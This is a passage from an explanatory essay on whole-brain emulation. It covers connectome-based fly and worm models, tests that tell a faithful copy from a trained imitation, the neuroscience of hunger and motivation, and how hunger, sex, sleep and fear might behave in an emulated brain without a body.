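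The same kind of training works for very different animals. *MIMIC-MJX* describes the software that Brunton's team used to train the sphinx. The software's developers also used it to train controllers for the bodies of a rat, a stick insect and a worm, and for a mouse's arm. Modellers copy recordings because movements learned by trial and error alone may look unnatural, according to *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of such models.

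In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to make a simulated rat move as real rats had moved. The network's activity predicted activity in the real rats' motor cortex and striatum (part of the basal ganglia) better than measurements of the rats' movements did, even though nobody had copied a rat's wiring into it. The network probably came to resemble the brain because both had to move the same kind of body. Broadly similar activity is therefore not enough to show that a model is a copy of a brain.

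### Worm brains with worm bodies

Worm models have also moved bodies of the right shape. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2024. Its brain model includes the neurons' shapes and connections, and the team used experimental data to make the neurons' combined activity realistic. The brain model runs in a closed loop with a lifelike body in a three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target, as real worms do.

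BAAIWorm has a much better biological basis than the sphinx, because the brain and body belong to the same animal and the modellers tried to match measured neural activity. But its movement alone can't show how good the copy is. Brunton's team set connection strengths as BAAIWorm did, by counting synapses and using each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Worm networks built this way have produced realistic movement in both a worm's body and a fly's.

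A worm brain had controlled legs before the sphinx. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* (2024) describes a model of the worm's nervous system that steers a robot with several legs. Whether a worm would have moved the same way matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy a particular animal, but not to an engineer who wants a useful robot.

### What the nerve cord adds

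Eon's trained controllers do much of the work that a real fly's nerve cord does. A connectome of the fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June 2026, suggests that this leaves out a large part of how flies control themselves. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps roughly 160,000 neurons in one female fly. Proofreaders spent nearly 39 person-years correcting the computer's tracing.

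The team calculated an "influence" score for every pair of neurons in the map to find out which neurons most affect the ones that drive muscles, glands and internal organs. Their program feeds a steady signal into one neuron and lets it spread through the network. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, where the weight is the fraction of its synapses that come from each partner. The score depends on how much signal has reached the second neuron once the activity settles.

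Most output neurons receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. The motor neurons of the pharynx (the throat), for example, respond mainly to sensors in the pharynx. Those sensors detect each movement of the pharynx and influence the next one, forming a local closed loop. Weaker, longer connections link different body parts. Signals from the crop, where a fly stores food, can reach the pharynx and might slow feeding as the crop fills.

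Descending neurons, and the ascending neurons that run the other way, help to coordinate these local loops. One descending neuron, DNp10, makes a fly extend its legs to land. An ascending neuron that receives signals from the legs could inhibit DNp10 and so stop the extension when a foot touches the surface. There are 1,316 descending neurons, more than the 1,031 output neurons, which suggests that the brain sends many specialised signals as well as a few broad commands. Eon's handful of descending neurons can represent only a small part of these signals.

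Brain regions for navigation and learning have relatively little influence on the output neurons. Bates and colleagues propose that these regions supervise certain actions while the local loops handle most of the control. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, who helped lead the project, said in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* that these regions are probably not the immediate cause of most actions. She also said it is a mystery how they affect behaviour so much through such weak connections.

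The scores are best used as a guide to experiments. They don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, so a high score could mean that one neuron starts an action or that it stops it. Researchers have identified both the sending and receiving neurons for only 18 percent of the detected synapses. Martha Bhattacharya of the University of Arizona told The Transmitter that experimenters still need to test what the loops do, because the anatomy may not predict behaviour accurately. Researchers have already found mismatches between wiring and measured activity in flies and worms.

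If the local loops work as the team proposes, a fly's brain without its cord would be missing much of the machinery for ordinary movement. The body would matter too, since a loop can't work properly if the sensors in a leg send the wrong signals. It isn't known whether the human nervous system shares this arrangement, but a person's spinal cord does learn skills, which suggests that a human brain copied without its cord might face a similar loss.

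### How to tell a copy from an imitation

Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in 2023, as The Transmitter notes in its essay on why brain models need bodies. The test measures how well an artificial animal's behaviour matches that of a real one. The sphinx would do well on a version that covered only walking. A better test is one that a faithful copy would pass and a trained imitation would probably fail.

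The most direct test is to replace the copied connectome with a random or shuffled network of the same size and train the decoder again for just as long. If the new animal behaves as well as the old one, the copied wiring contributed nothing that the test could detect. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the sphinx suggests this kind of comparison is an important control. The comparison should include tasks that aren't rhythmic, such as finding food by smell, because even a poor network may provide enough rhythm for walking.

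Researchers can also silence a neuron and see whether the model goes wrong in the same way as the animal. Shiu and colleagues did this without a simulated body. In their model, six neurons were necessary for a fly to extend its proboscis to water, and silencing five of them in living flies reduced the response. Five other neurons were unnecessary in the model, and silencing four of them in living flies made no difference. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes similar experiments on a complete worm connectome with a simulated body, which the researcher used to propose new circuits for responding to touch. Silencing the same neurons in living worms would test the model.

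Silencing DNa02 in Eon's fly would impair its steering, but only because Eon's engineers connected DNa02 to the steering by hand. Researchers would learn more by silencing neurons several steps earlier in the brain, whose effects nobody built in. They would also have to leave the decoder unchanged, since further training could make it compensate for the silenced neurons.

A faithful copy should also cope with conditions its makers never trained it for. Vaxenburg's team trained its virtual fly separately to walk over steep hills. A copy of a fly's brain and nerve cord, in a sufficiently accurate body, should manage hills without that training because the original fly could. Researchers could add a small weight to one leg or tilt the floor, then compare the first few steps with those of living flies. An artificial controller with enough varied practice might also pass, so this test is most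 useful when the conditions are very different from those in the training data.

Researchers could also compare activity neuron by neuron. Aldarondo's rat shows why a broad resemblance is not enough, but it would be much harder for an imitation to match how thousands of identified neurons respond to stimuli that are new to it. The comparison would need recordings from living animals that nobody had used to build or adjust the model.

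None of these tests shows that a model has copied one particular animal instead of a typical member of its species. The fly that Bates and colleagues mapped offers an unusual chance to check. Before they dissected it, they let it walk through a Y-shaped maze for two hours, and it turned right in 70 percent of 582 choices. Only about 3 percent of the flies they tested favoured the right more strongly. If the fly's wiring causes this bias, an emulation of it should also favour the right, whereas a controller trained on recordings of many flies would not be expected to. Over 582 turns, chance would rarely shift the result by more than about four percentage points, so the difference should be easy to see. The bias could also come from something outside the connectome, such as a slightly weaker leg, which the modellers would have to rule out before concluding that an emulation without the bias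 was a poor copy.

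## Where do an animal's desires come from?

Eon's virtual fly has almost no equivalent of hunger. Biologists understand hunger best in mice, where they have traced it from chemicals in the blood to a small group of brain cells, and from those cells to the animal's behavior. Hunger is therefore the clearest example of how a drive works. Studying it also helps test the common idea that everything an animal wants comes from its need to eat.

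### The hunger circuit

An empty stomach releases *ghrelin*, a hormone that promotes eating. Fat cells release *leptin*, so an animal with large fat reserves has more of it in its blood. During a meal, the gut adds faster signals, such as the hormones cholecystokinin and peptide YY. All of these affect the *hypothalamus*, a small region at the base of the brain that also helps regulate body temperature, water balance and much else.

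One part of the hypothalamus contains the *AgRP neurons*, named after a protein they release. Fasting and ghrelin make them fire faster. Food in the gut slows them within minutes, in proportion to its calories, while leptin takes hours to have an effect. Neighbouring *POMC neurons* do the opposite job. They are most active when energy is plentiful, and they reduce eating.

Early attempts to study AgRP neurons gave conflicting results. Killing them in adult mice nearly stopped the animals eating, but killing them in newborns made little difference, perhaps because a young brain can compensate. Krashes, Koda and colleagues avoided this problem in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice* (2011) by making the neurons easy to switch on and off. They used a virus to give the neurons an artificial receptor that responds to an otherwise inactive drug, then injected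 the drug into well-fed mice during the day, when mice normally eat little.

Within 30 minutes, the mice had eaten nearly four times as much as the controls. When the team repeated the injections twice a day for five days, the mice gained 4.6 grams, including 2.9 grams of fat, and they lost it all within five days of the last dose. Reducing the activity of the same neurons at nightfall, when mice usually start eating, made the mice eat less.

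The mice also worked for food. In one test, they had to poke their noses into a hole once for the first pellet, four times for the second, seven for the third and so on. Well-fed mice with active AgRP neurons kept going about as long as they did after a 24-hour fast. In a second test, they searched and dug for hours when the cage had no food, but when food was available they ate and showed none of this extra activity. The effects were large, though the first test used only six mice and the second only four.

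*AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (Aponte et al., 2011) reports a similar result with light. Activating only 800 neurons made mice eat voraciously, rather than drink, within minutes, although they had never experienced the stimulation before. Over an hour they ate about 20 times as much as controls, according to AOCS's *How to control eating behavior--in mice* (2011).

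Eight hundred cells can't hold the instructions for walking, digging and chewing, so they must be recruiting skills stored elsewhere in the brain. Which skill appears depends on the situation. A mouse eats if there is food, pokes its nose into a hole if that produces food, and searches if neither is possible. This flexibility separates a drive from a reflex like the knee jerk, which produces the same movement every time.

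### Why hunger neurons go quiet before the first bite

AgRP neurons become less active when a hungry mouse detects food, mostly before it starts to eat. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and recorded the glow through an optical fibre in the brain. An injection of ghrelin raised the signal by 71 percent within five minutes, as expected. When ten mice that had fasted overnight were given a pellet of ordinary food, the signal fell by 37 percent, and 96 percent of the fall came before the first bite. If the neurons simply measured the body's need for energy, the signal should have fallen gradually as the mice digested the meal.

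A rubber stopper the size of a pellet had little effect on the neurons' signal. Peanut butter lowered the signal even in a container the mice couldn't open. Mice that had eaten freely didn't respond to ordinary food, but peanut butter still reduced their signal by 24 percent. The neurons' activity therefore depends on what food is nearby and how good it is, as well as on the body's state.

It was unclear how these cells could cause eating if they fall silent at the start of a meal. Zachary Knight, who led the work, suggested that they mainly control the search for food. He told UCSF (2015) that drugs aimed at them might affect "the decision to go to the grocery store" more than the decision to take another bite.

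His laboratory then found that the neurons' effect outlasts their activity. Chen, Lin and colleagues (*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, 2016) used light to stimulate the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, and switched the light off when food arrived. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night's fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake during the test from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect stopped growing after about 30 minutes of stimulation, and was only slightly weaker if the mice had to wait half an hour for the food. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* identifies neuropeptide Y, which the neurons release, as the carrier of this signal.

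Thirst doesn't work this way. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice while water was available, the animals licked the spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 times for controls. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on later drinking. Two drives that look alike from outside can therefore depend on different chemistry, so a modeller couldn't assume that a good model of one would work for the other.

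*A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes another group of neurons that responds to the smell of food and reduces how much the animal then eats. Some obesity drugs imitate gut hormones called incretins. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* (2025) reports that these drugs quieten AgRP neurons in mice, and that the mice regained part of their appetite when researchers used light to switch the neurons back on.

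Researchers disagree about whether mice find the activity of these neurons pleasant or unpleasant. Chen and colleagues concluded that it is rewarding and makes food more attractive. In other experiments, mice avoided having the neurons switched on and came to prefer places and flavours they associated with the neurons being switched off. Both could be true, since hunger may be unpleasant when there is no food but enjoyable at the start of a meal. But the experiments in which mice avoided the activity fit an older theory, in which reward is relief from a need.

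### Reward as a shrinking deficit

The psychologist Clark Hull made drive reduction the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt it in mathematical form. They describe the body's state as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood glucose and temperature, each with a set point hᵢ*. Drive is the distance between the two:

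D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If eating or some other action changes the body's state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n is 4, m is 2 and the animal needs only food. Drive is then the square of the food deficit. A meal worth 10 units takes an animal from a deficit of 20 to one of 10, so the reward is 20² − 10² = 300. For an animal with a deficit of 10, the reward for the same meal is 10² − 0² = 100. An animal with no deficit would overshoot by 10, so its reward would be 0² − 10² = −100.

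The same equation explains why one need can reduce the value of meeting another. Suppose the animal with a food deficit of 10 also has a water deficit of 20. Its drive is √(10⁴ + 20⁴), or about 412. The meal removes the food deficit and leaves a drive of 400, so it is worth about 12 instead of 100. Real animals also show competition between needs. For example, hunger reduces sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

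Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal that seeks this kind of reward will also keep its body stable, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Adding up all the rewards from now on gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The animal can't change D₀, so it can gain more reward only by keeping its later deficits small. Without discounting, the total would be just the first drive minus the last. An animal that starved for a week before eating would then do as well as one that ate straight away.

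The model also explains cases that were a problem for Hull's theory. An animal learns to act before it has a deficit, because it can predict one. In one experiment, researchers gave animals alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

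Another problem for Hull was that animals don't find food injected into a vein rewarding, even though it reduces their deficit. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain can't wait for digestion, so it estimates a food's value from its taste and smell. This could also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no energy. Thirsty animals will learn to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Yet water by either route makes them stop drinking, and when they stop depends only on the total amount. The brain seems to use taste to learn what to seek, and the state of the body to decide when to stop.

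*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* has since applied the theory to salt, which animals seek much more when they lack it. The theory fits eating for pleasure less well. A person who has just finished dinner can still want cake, though the equation gives it a negative reward. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T for especially tasty food. If T is 150, the meal that was worth −100 to an animal with no deficit is worth 50, and the animal overeats. The equation then gives the right behaviour, but T doesn't measure any need. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, treats tastiness as a partly independent system that sometimes has its strongest effect on animals that are already full.

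### Wanting and liking

Most psychologists moved away from drive reduction long before 2014. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes how they came to see motivation more as a pull toward attractive things than as a push from unpleasant needs. The body's state still matters, because hunger makes the smell of bread more attractive. But the smell can also start a desire by itself.

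Berridge divides reward into two processes. *Liking* is the pleasure of getting something. *Wanting* is the pull of a reward, or a cue for it, on attention and behaviour, and it depends heavily on dopamine. He distinguishes wanting in this sense from a considered desire, such as a smoker's wish to live to 80. The smoker can hold that wish sincerely and still feel a strong pull towards a cigarette he no longer enjoys.

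Rats can't report pleasure, so researchers measure liking from their faces. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* explains that rodents, other primates and human infants make many of the same expressions when they taste something sweet or bitter. The method has revealed small "hotspots" where a drug can increase liking. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes one in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. An opioid drug injected there tripled rats' signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar, but only within about a cubic millimetre. At another spot, the drug reduced those signs. Yet rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever researchers injected the drug in the surrounding area, including the spot where it made sugar less enjoyable. That result is hard to explain if wanting and liking are the same thing.

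The evidence from people is weaker. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, while those shown angry faces did the opposite. Neither group reported any change in mood, and the faces had no such effect on volunteers who weren't thirsty. This suggests that wanting can change without any conscious feeling, though researchers have often found it hard to replicate the results of experiments with unseen images.

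### Starving beside food

Animals need dopamine to want things. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled a gene that neurons need to make dopamine, then restored it in the cells that use it to make noradrenaline. The mice seemed normal at birth but moved less and less, stopped eating after a few weeks, and starved by four weeks of age unless treated. An injection of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, makes them active and hungry within minutes. *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that each dose works for about ten hours.

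The mice can still detect their need for food. In *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004), researchers gave them drugs that either lowered their blood glucose or stopped their cells from using it. Their bodies adjusted blood glucose roughly normally, but unlike ordinary mice they didn't eat. They also seem to retain their taste for pleasant things, since *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson’s Disease* notes that they strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. The loss extends beyond food. *Peptide YY Causes Apathy-Like Behavior via the Dopamine D2 Receptor* reports that they build much poorer nests until they receive L-DOPA.

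These results fit Berridge's view that dopamine is necessary for wanting but not for liking. But dopamine also helps control movement, so some of the starvation may come from clumsiness. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* points out that the mice have trouble with hard pellets. When given soft gel, they began meals about as often as normal mice, even three days after their last dose, though they ate less in total. So the usual story, that the animal sits beside its food with no desire for it, is probably too simple.

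Hunger and dopamine are closely connected in normal animals. Keramati and Gutkin note that dopamine neurons have receptors for ghrelin, leptin and insulin. Ghrelin excites these neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. A copied brain would need those signals, or good substitutes, for food to become more attractive as its simulated body ran short of energy.

People can also lose the initiative to start things, a condition called *abulia*. It sometimes follows damage to the basal ganglia or to the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. In severe cases, a person may sit for hours without speaking or starting any activity, and may report having nothing in mind. In 1994, Kailash Bhatia and David Marsden reviewed 240 patients with damage to the basal ganglia and found abulia in 13 percent.

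In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients who did almost nothing on their own but could carry out quite complicated tasks when asked. Some had normal scores on intelligence tests. Such patients can move and reason, so they must lack something else that normally starts action. Drugs that imitate dopamine have helped some people with abulia, which suggests a link with the mice, although brain damage rarely affects only one chemical or one ability.

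An emulation with the same fault could pass every test of memory, language and movement that its builders set, then do nothing once they stopped prompting it. To detect the fault, they would need to leave it alone and see whether it started anything on its own.

### Four kinds of drive

Hunger depends on the body more directly than many other drives do. The table sorts them by what the body contributes.

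| Kind of drive | Examples | What the body contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic needs | Hunger, thirst, salt appetite, seeking warmth | Supplies that staying alive uses up, and sensors that detect the shortage |
| Hormone-dependent drives | Sex, some parental behaviour | Hormones that make the brain more responsive to a partner or infant |
| Sleep pressure | Sleepiness after a long day | Mostly changes in the brain itself during waking, plus a daily clock |
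| Drives with no known bodily deficit | Curiosity, attachment | No shortage that anyone has identified |

Sexual desire differs from hunger in that an animal can go without sex indefinitely, and no known store in its body runs low when it does. But the desire still depends on glands outside the brain. Castrated male rats usually lose interest in mating over several weeks, and testosterone restores it. Men who take drugs that suppress testosterone also tend to lose desire, though to varying degrees. Past experience and the presence of an attractive partner also matter, so hormone levels alone don't predict behaviour.

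Sleep pressure is a bodily need that mainly involves the brain. A chemical called adenosine builds up in parts of the brain while an animal is awake and makes it sleepy. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine's receptors. Dolphins can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, which suggests that sleepiness does not come only from something in the blood, since both halves share the same blood.

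Curiosity is harder to connect with any bodily need. In 1953 Robert Butler found that monkeys in a closed box would learn to open a window when the only reward was a look outside. Monkeys will also choose to find out early how much juice they are about to get, even though knowing doesn't change the amount. Some dopamine neurons respond to both the juice and this information. Curiosity may therefore use much of the same machinery as hunger without needing a bodily need to start it.

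Infant monkeys need milk to survive, but it isn't what attaches them to a mother. Many psychologists once thought feeding explained infants' attachment to their mothers, and Harry Harlow tested this in the 1950s by giving infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even when only the wire mother gave milk, the infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. Harlow warmed both, so heat doesn't explain the choice.

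### How much does eating explain?

Eating and metabolism explain much of what animals do from hour to hour. A hungry mouse will work hard for food and search for hours to find it, and hunger can suppress almost all its other desires. Every other activity also uses energy that the animal eventually has to replace.

Curious animals find more food, and infants that stay close to their mothers are more likely to be fed and protected. Natural selection may have favoured curiosity and attachment partly for those reasons. But a drive's evolutionary history is different from its present cause. Hunger wasn't what made Butler's monkeys look out of the window, and feeding them more wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

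Keramati and Gutkin's account is strongest for bodily quantities such as glucose, water and temperature, which an experimenter can measure before the animal acts. A defender of drive reduction could add novelty to their list and say that the monkeys had a deficit of it, and the equations would still work. But nobody can measure a novelty deficit in the blood, so the only evidence for it would be that the monkeys wanted to look. Keramati and Gutkin developed their theory partly to avoid this kind of circular definition, in which animals seek rewards and a reward is whatever animals seek.

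Some animals have strong drives even after they have stopped eating for good. Adult mayflies have no working mouthparts and live for a few days at most, yet they fly, gather in swarms and mate. They use energy they stored as larvae, so they still depend on metabolism.

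## What would happen to hunger, sex, fatigue and fear in a copy that does not eat?

An emulated brain would keep its hunger circuits but have no stomach. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would inherit human desires "even when those desires are no longer functional". Yet he writes in *The Age of Em* that they "need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain", a line the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his critique for Econlib (2016). Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes a stronger version, in which emulations in virtual reality "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain".

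Both claims can be true, but only if somebody sets the bodily signals. In an emulation, the hunger neurons would respond to whatever hormone levels the software supplied. To keep those neurons without the emulation feeling hungry, the software would have to continually supply the hormone levels of a well-fed body.

Caplan asks why owners wouldn't threaten emulations with hunger to make them work. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate such workers well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if hurt, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Whoever is right, an emulation could eat to relieve its hunger only if the software allowed it.

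### Three ways to replace the body's signals

The builders could simulate digestion and the glands closely enough for hormone and nutrient levels to rise and fall as they do in a living person. They could also hold every level at a fixed value, such as that of someone who had lunch an hour ago, or leave the signals out.

Leaving out a signal from the body can itself affect how an emulation behaves. If a model neuron has receptors for leptin, the hormone that fat cells release, but no leptin ever arrives, the neuron will behave as it would in a body with no fat. If the model has no leptin receptors, the neuron will keep whatever excitability the modellers gave it. They might have measured that excitability in tissue from a patient who had fasted before surgery, and so fixed the emulation's level of hunger without meaning to.

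To simulate the changes instead, the builders could start with one simple equation for each hormone,

dh/dt = p(t) − kh

where h is the amount in the blood, p is the rate at which the body produces it and k is the fraction the body clears each minute. For a hormone with a half-life of 30 minutes, k is about 0.023. Such equations need little computing, but someone has to work out p. Sandberg told Gizmodo that researchers can map which neurons have receptors for these chemicals, but that "the headache is figuring out what affects their production".

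The hormone ghrelin shows why hunger would be hard to simulate. In 2001 David Cummings and colleagues found that people's ghrelin nearly doubled just before each meal and fell within an hour of eating. Expectation may matter as well as an empty stomach. Alia Crum and colleagues (2011) gave 46 people the same 380-calorie milkshake twice, labelled once as a 620-calorie indulgence and once as a 140-calorie diet drink. Ghrelin fell more steeply after the "indulgent" shake. If larger experiments confirm this, a realistic ghrelin signal will depend partly on what the emulation believes it is eating.

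Gut bacteria may also affect mood and appetite. Sandberg suggests people could find out which bacteria matter by changing their own before they upload. Zanichelli and colleagues say a faithful emulation might need hormones, but that their importance is uncertain.

### When eating changes nothing

Fixed levels would break the link between eating and hunger. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, where reward is a fall in drive, a meal that never moves the reading for food is worth nothing:

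r = D(H) − D(H + 0) = 0

An emulation held at its set point would feel no hunger and get no relief from food. If the builders held it at a deficit, it would stay hungry however much it ate.

The copy might still eat, because the brain in this model judges food by its taste before digestion begins. In the table, drive is the square of the food deficit, and the meal tastes as if it is worth 10 units.

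| Food deficit | Drive before the meal | Reward expected from the taste | Drive after the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, in a living body | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Held at 20 | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Held at 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

With its deficit held at 20, the emulation would expect the full reward from every meal and be just as hungry afterwards, so it would probably go on eating. Robert Young, James Gibbs and colleagues (1974) saw something similar in hungry rats fitted with a tube that drained liquid food from the stomach as they swallowed it. The rats kept drinking without the usual signs of fullness. Rats in such experiments also tend to drink more over the first few sessions, apparently because they stop associating the taste with fullness.

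With its deficit held at zero, the emulation would find an ordinary meal about as appealing as a second dinner right after the first, though it could still want a treat such as cake.

### Hunger and craving

The few people born unable to make working leptin show what leaving out a single hormone can do. *Long-Term Stabilization Effects of Leptin on Brain Functions in a Leptin-Deficient Patient* describes such people as severely obese, with a strong urge to overeat and an impaired sense of fullness. Without working leptin, their brains get no signal that their bodies have plenty of fat.

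*When Leptin Is Not There* reports that three adults from one Turkish family lost 60, 76 and 47.5 kilograms in 18 months when treated with leptin. *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* describes two other patients who looked at pictures of food in a brain scanner. Before treatment, the more they liked a food, the more active part of the striatum was, whether or not they had just eaten. After treatment, this was true only when they had fasted. The result comes from only two patients, but it suggests that leptin helps a meal reduce the appeal of the next one.

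These patients also partly test the effect of fixed hormone levels in humans, because their leptin comes from a dose that doctors choose, not from their own fat. Their other signals still change with each meal, which is probably why their hunger can come and go normally. One patient gained weight at times until doctors adjusted the dose. Builders of an emulation might likewise be able to fix the slow signals if they simulated the fast ones and checked the settings occasionally.

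Leptin may also change the brain's structure. *The Effects of Leptin Replacement on Neural Plasticity* reports increases in grey matter in areas that help regulate hunger, and changes in brain activity. An emulation whose structure could not change in this way would reproduce only part of the hormone's effect.

Gut signals can affect desires for things other than food. The drug semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, but semaglutide stays in the blood for weeks. A weekly injection therefore comes close to holding one fullness signal at a high fixed value.

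Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults who were not trying to drink less. After about two months, participants could have their favourite alcoholic drink in a laboratory for two hours. Those on semaglutide drank less, though only 25 people provided complete data. Their weekly cravings also fell more than the placebo group's. But the drug didn't reduce the number of days they drank, and it didn't help them wait longer when the researchers paid them to delay the first drink.

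Klausen, Justesen and colleagues' *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026) tested a higher dose in 108 people with obesity who wanted treatment for alcohol use disorder. Everyone could also have cognitive behavioural therapy. Over 26 weeks, the share of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones during the injections so that the click of the pen wouldn't reveal which they were getting, although nausea may have given some of them a clue. According to NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), doctors would need to treat 4.3 patients for one to benefit, compared with seven or more for approved alcohol medicines.

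It isn't clear how the drug works. In *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, Singh and Das (2026) consider a direct effect on the brain's reward system, but also earlier fullness, weight loss and nausea. They note that in another trial semaglutide tablets reduced everyday craving but not the craving that researchers provoked in the laboratory. If the effect on reward is real, a badly set gut signal could change how much an emulation wanted alcohol or cigarettes, as well as food.

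### Sexual desire

A fixed level of testosterone might work much better for sexual desire than a fixed level of hormones would for hunger, because sex doesn't refill a store of testosterone as a meal refills the body's store of energy. The level would still have to be high enough. Joel Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) used a drug to shut down testosterone production in 400 healthy men, then gave them a gel containing one of several doses of testosterone, or none, for 16 weeks. Desire was lower in men given lower doses. About half the men also took a drug that stops the body from turning testosterone into oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, and this reduced desire further. So supplying testosterone alone would be enough only if the emulation also modelled that conversion.

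Testosterone seems to have a smaller effect on women's desire. In a 2019 review of trials, Rakibul Islam, Susan Davis and colleagues found that postmenopausal women who took it had about one more satisfying sexual experience a month than those on placebo.

Some hormones can't be held at their average level without changing what they do. The brain normally keeps the sex glands working by releasing pulses of the hormone GnRH. The drug that Finkelstein's team used imitates GnRH but acts continuously, and after a few weeks the pituitary gland stops responding. An emulation with a realistic pituitary and a steady supply of GnRH could stop producing testosterone in the same way.

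A mistake with one drive can also affect another. The man among the three Turkish patients had not gone through puberty, but leptin treatment made his facial hair grow and his sexual organs develop. If the builders simulated the control of sex hormones but left out leptin, the emulation could be ravenous and have less sexual desire.

### Tiredness

Builders could easily keep an emulation's muscles from tiring by not modelling muscle fatigue. Sleepiness is harder to remove because it arises mainly in the brain. David Elmenhorst and colleagues (2017) kept volunteers awake for 52 hours and found that more of the brain's adenosine receptors had become available. Receptor availability returned to normal after a long sleep. Julia Rétey and colleagues (2005) found that people who inherit a slower enzyme for breaking down adenosine sleep more deeply.

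A widely used model, which Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Alexander Borbély published in 1984, describes sleep pressure S on a scale from 0 to 1. With t in hours and S₀ as the starting pressure,

awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S(t) = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night wakes with a sleep pressure of about 0.09 and goes to bed at about 0.62. After 40 hours awake, the pressure is about 0.90. An emulation with its sleep pressure fixed at 0.62 would always feel ready for bed, and sleeping would not help. One fixed at 0.09 would always feel fresh. Leaving out adenosine might resemble a permanent dose of caffeine.

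An emulation that never felt sleepy might still need sleep. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli have proposed that synapses grow stronger overall while we are awake and that sleep weakens them again, which would leave room for new learning. If they are right, the synapses of an emulation that learns as a person does would also keep growing stronger, and its builders would need to let it sleep or find another way to weaken them.

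Some of the harm from sleep loss may come from the body rather than the brain. Alexandra Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) found that sleep-deprived flies and mice built up damaging molecules in the gut, and that flies could live a normal lifespan without much sleep if given antioxidants. An emulation without a gut would avoid that damage.

### Fear without a pounding heart

Fear often begins with something a person sees, hears or remembers, so a copied brain should still be able to feel it. Knowing that it was safe might not calm the copy much. Michael Meehan and colleagues (2002) had volunteers stand beside a virtual pit about six metres deep, and the volunteers' heart rates rose even though they knew they were in an ordinary room.

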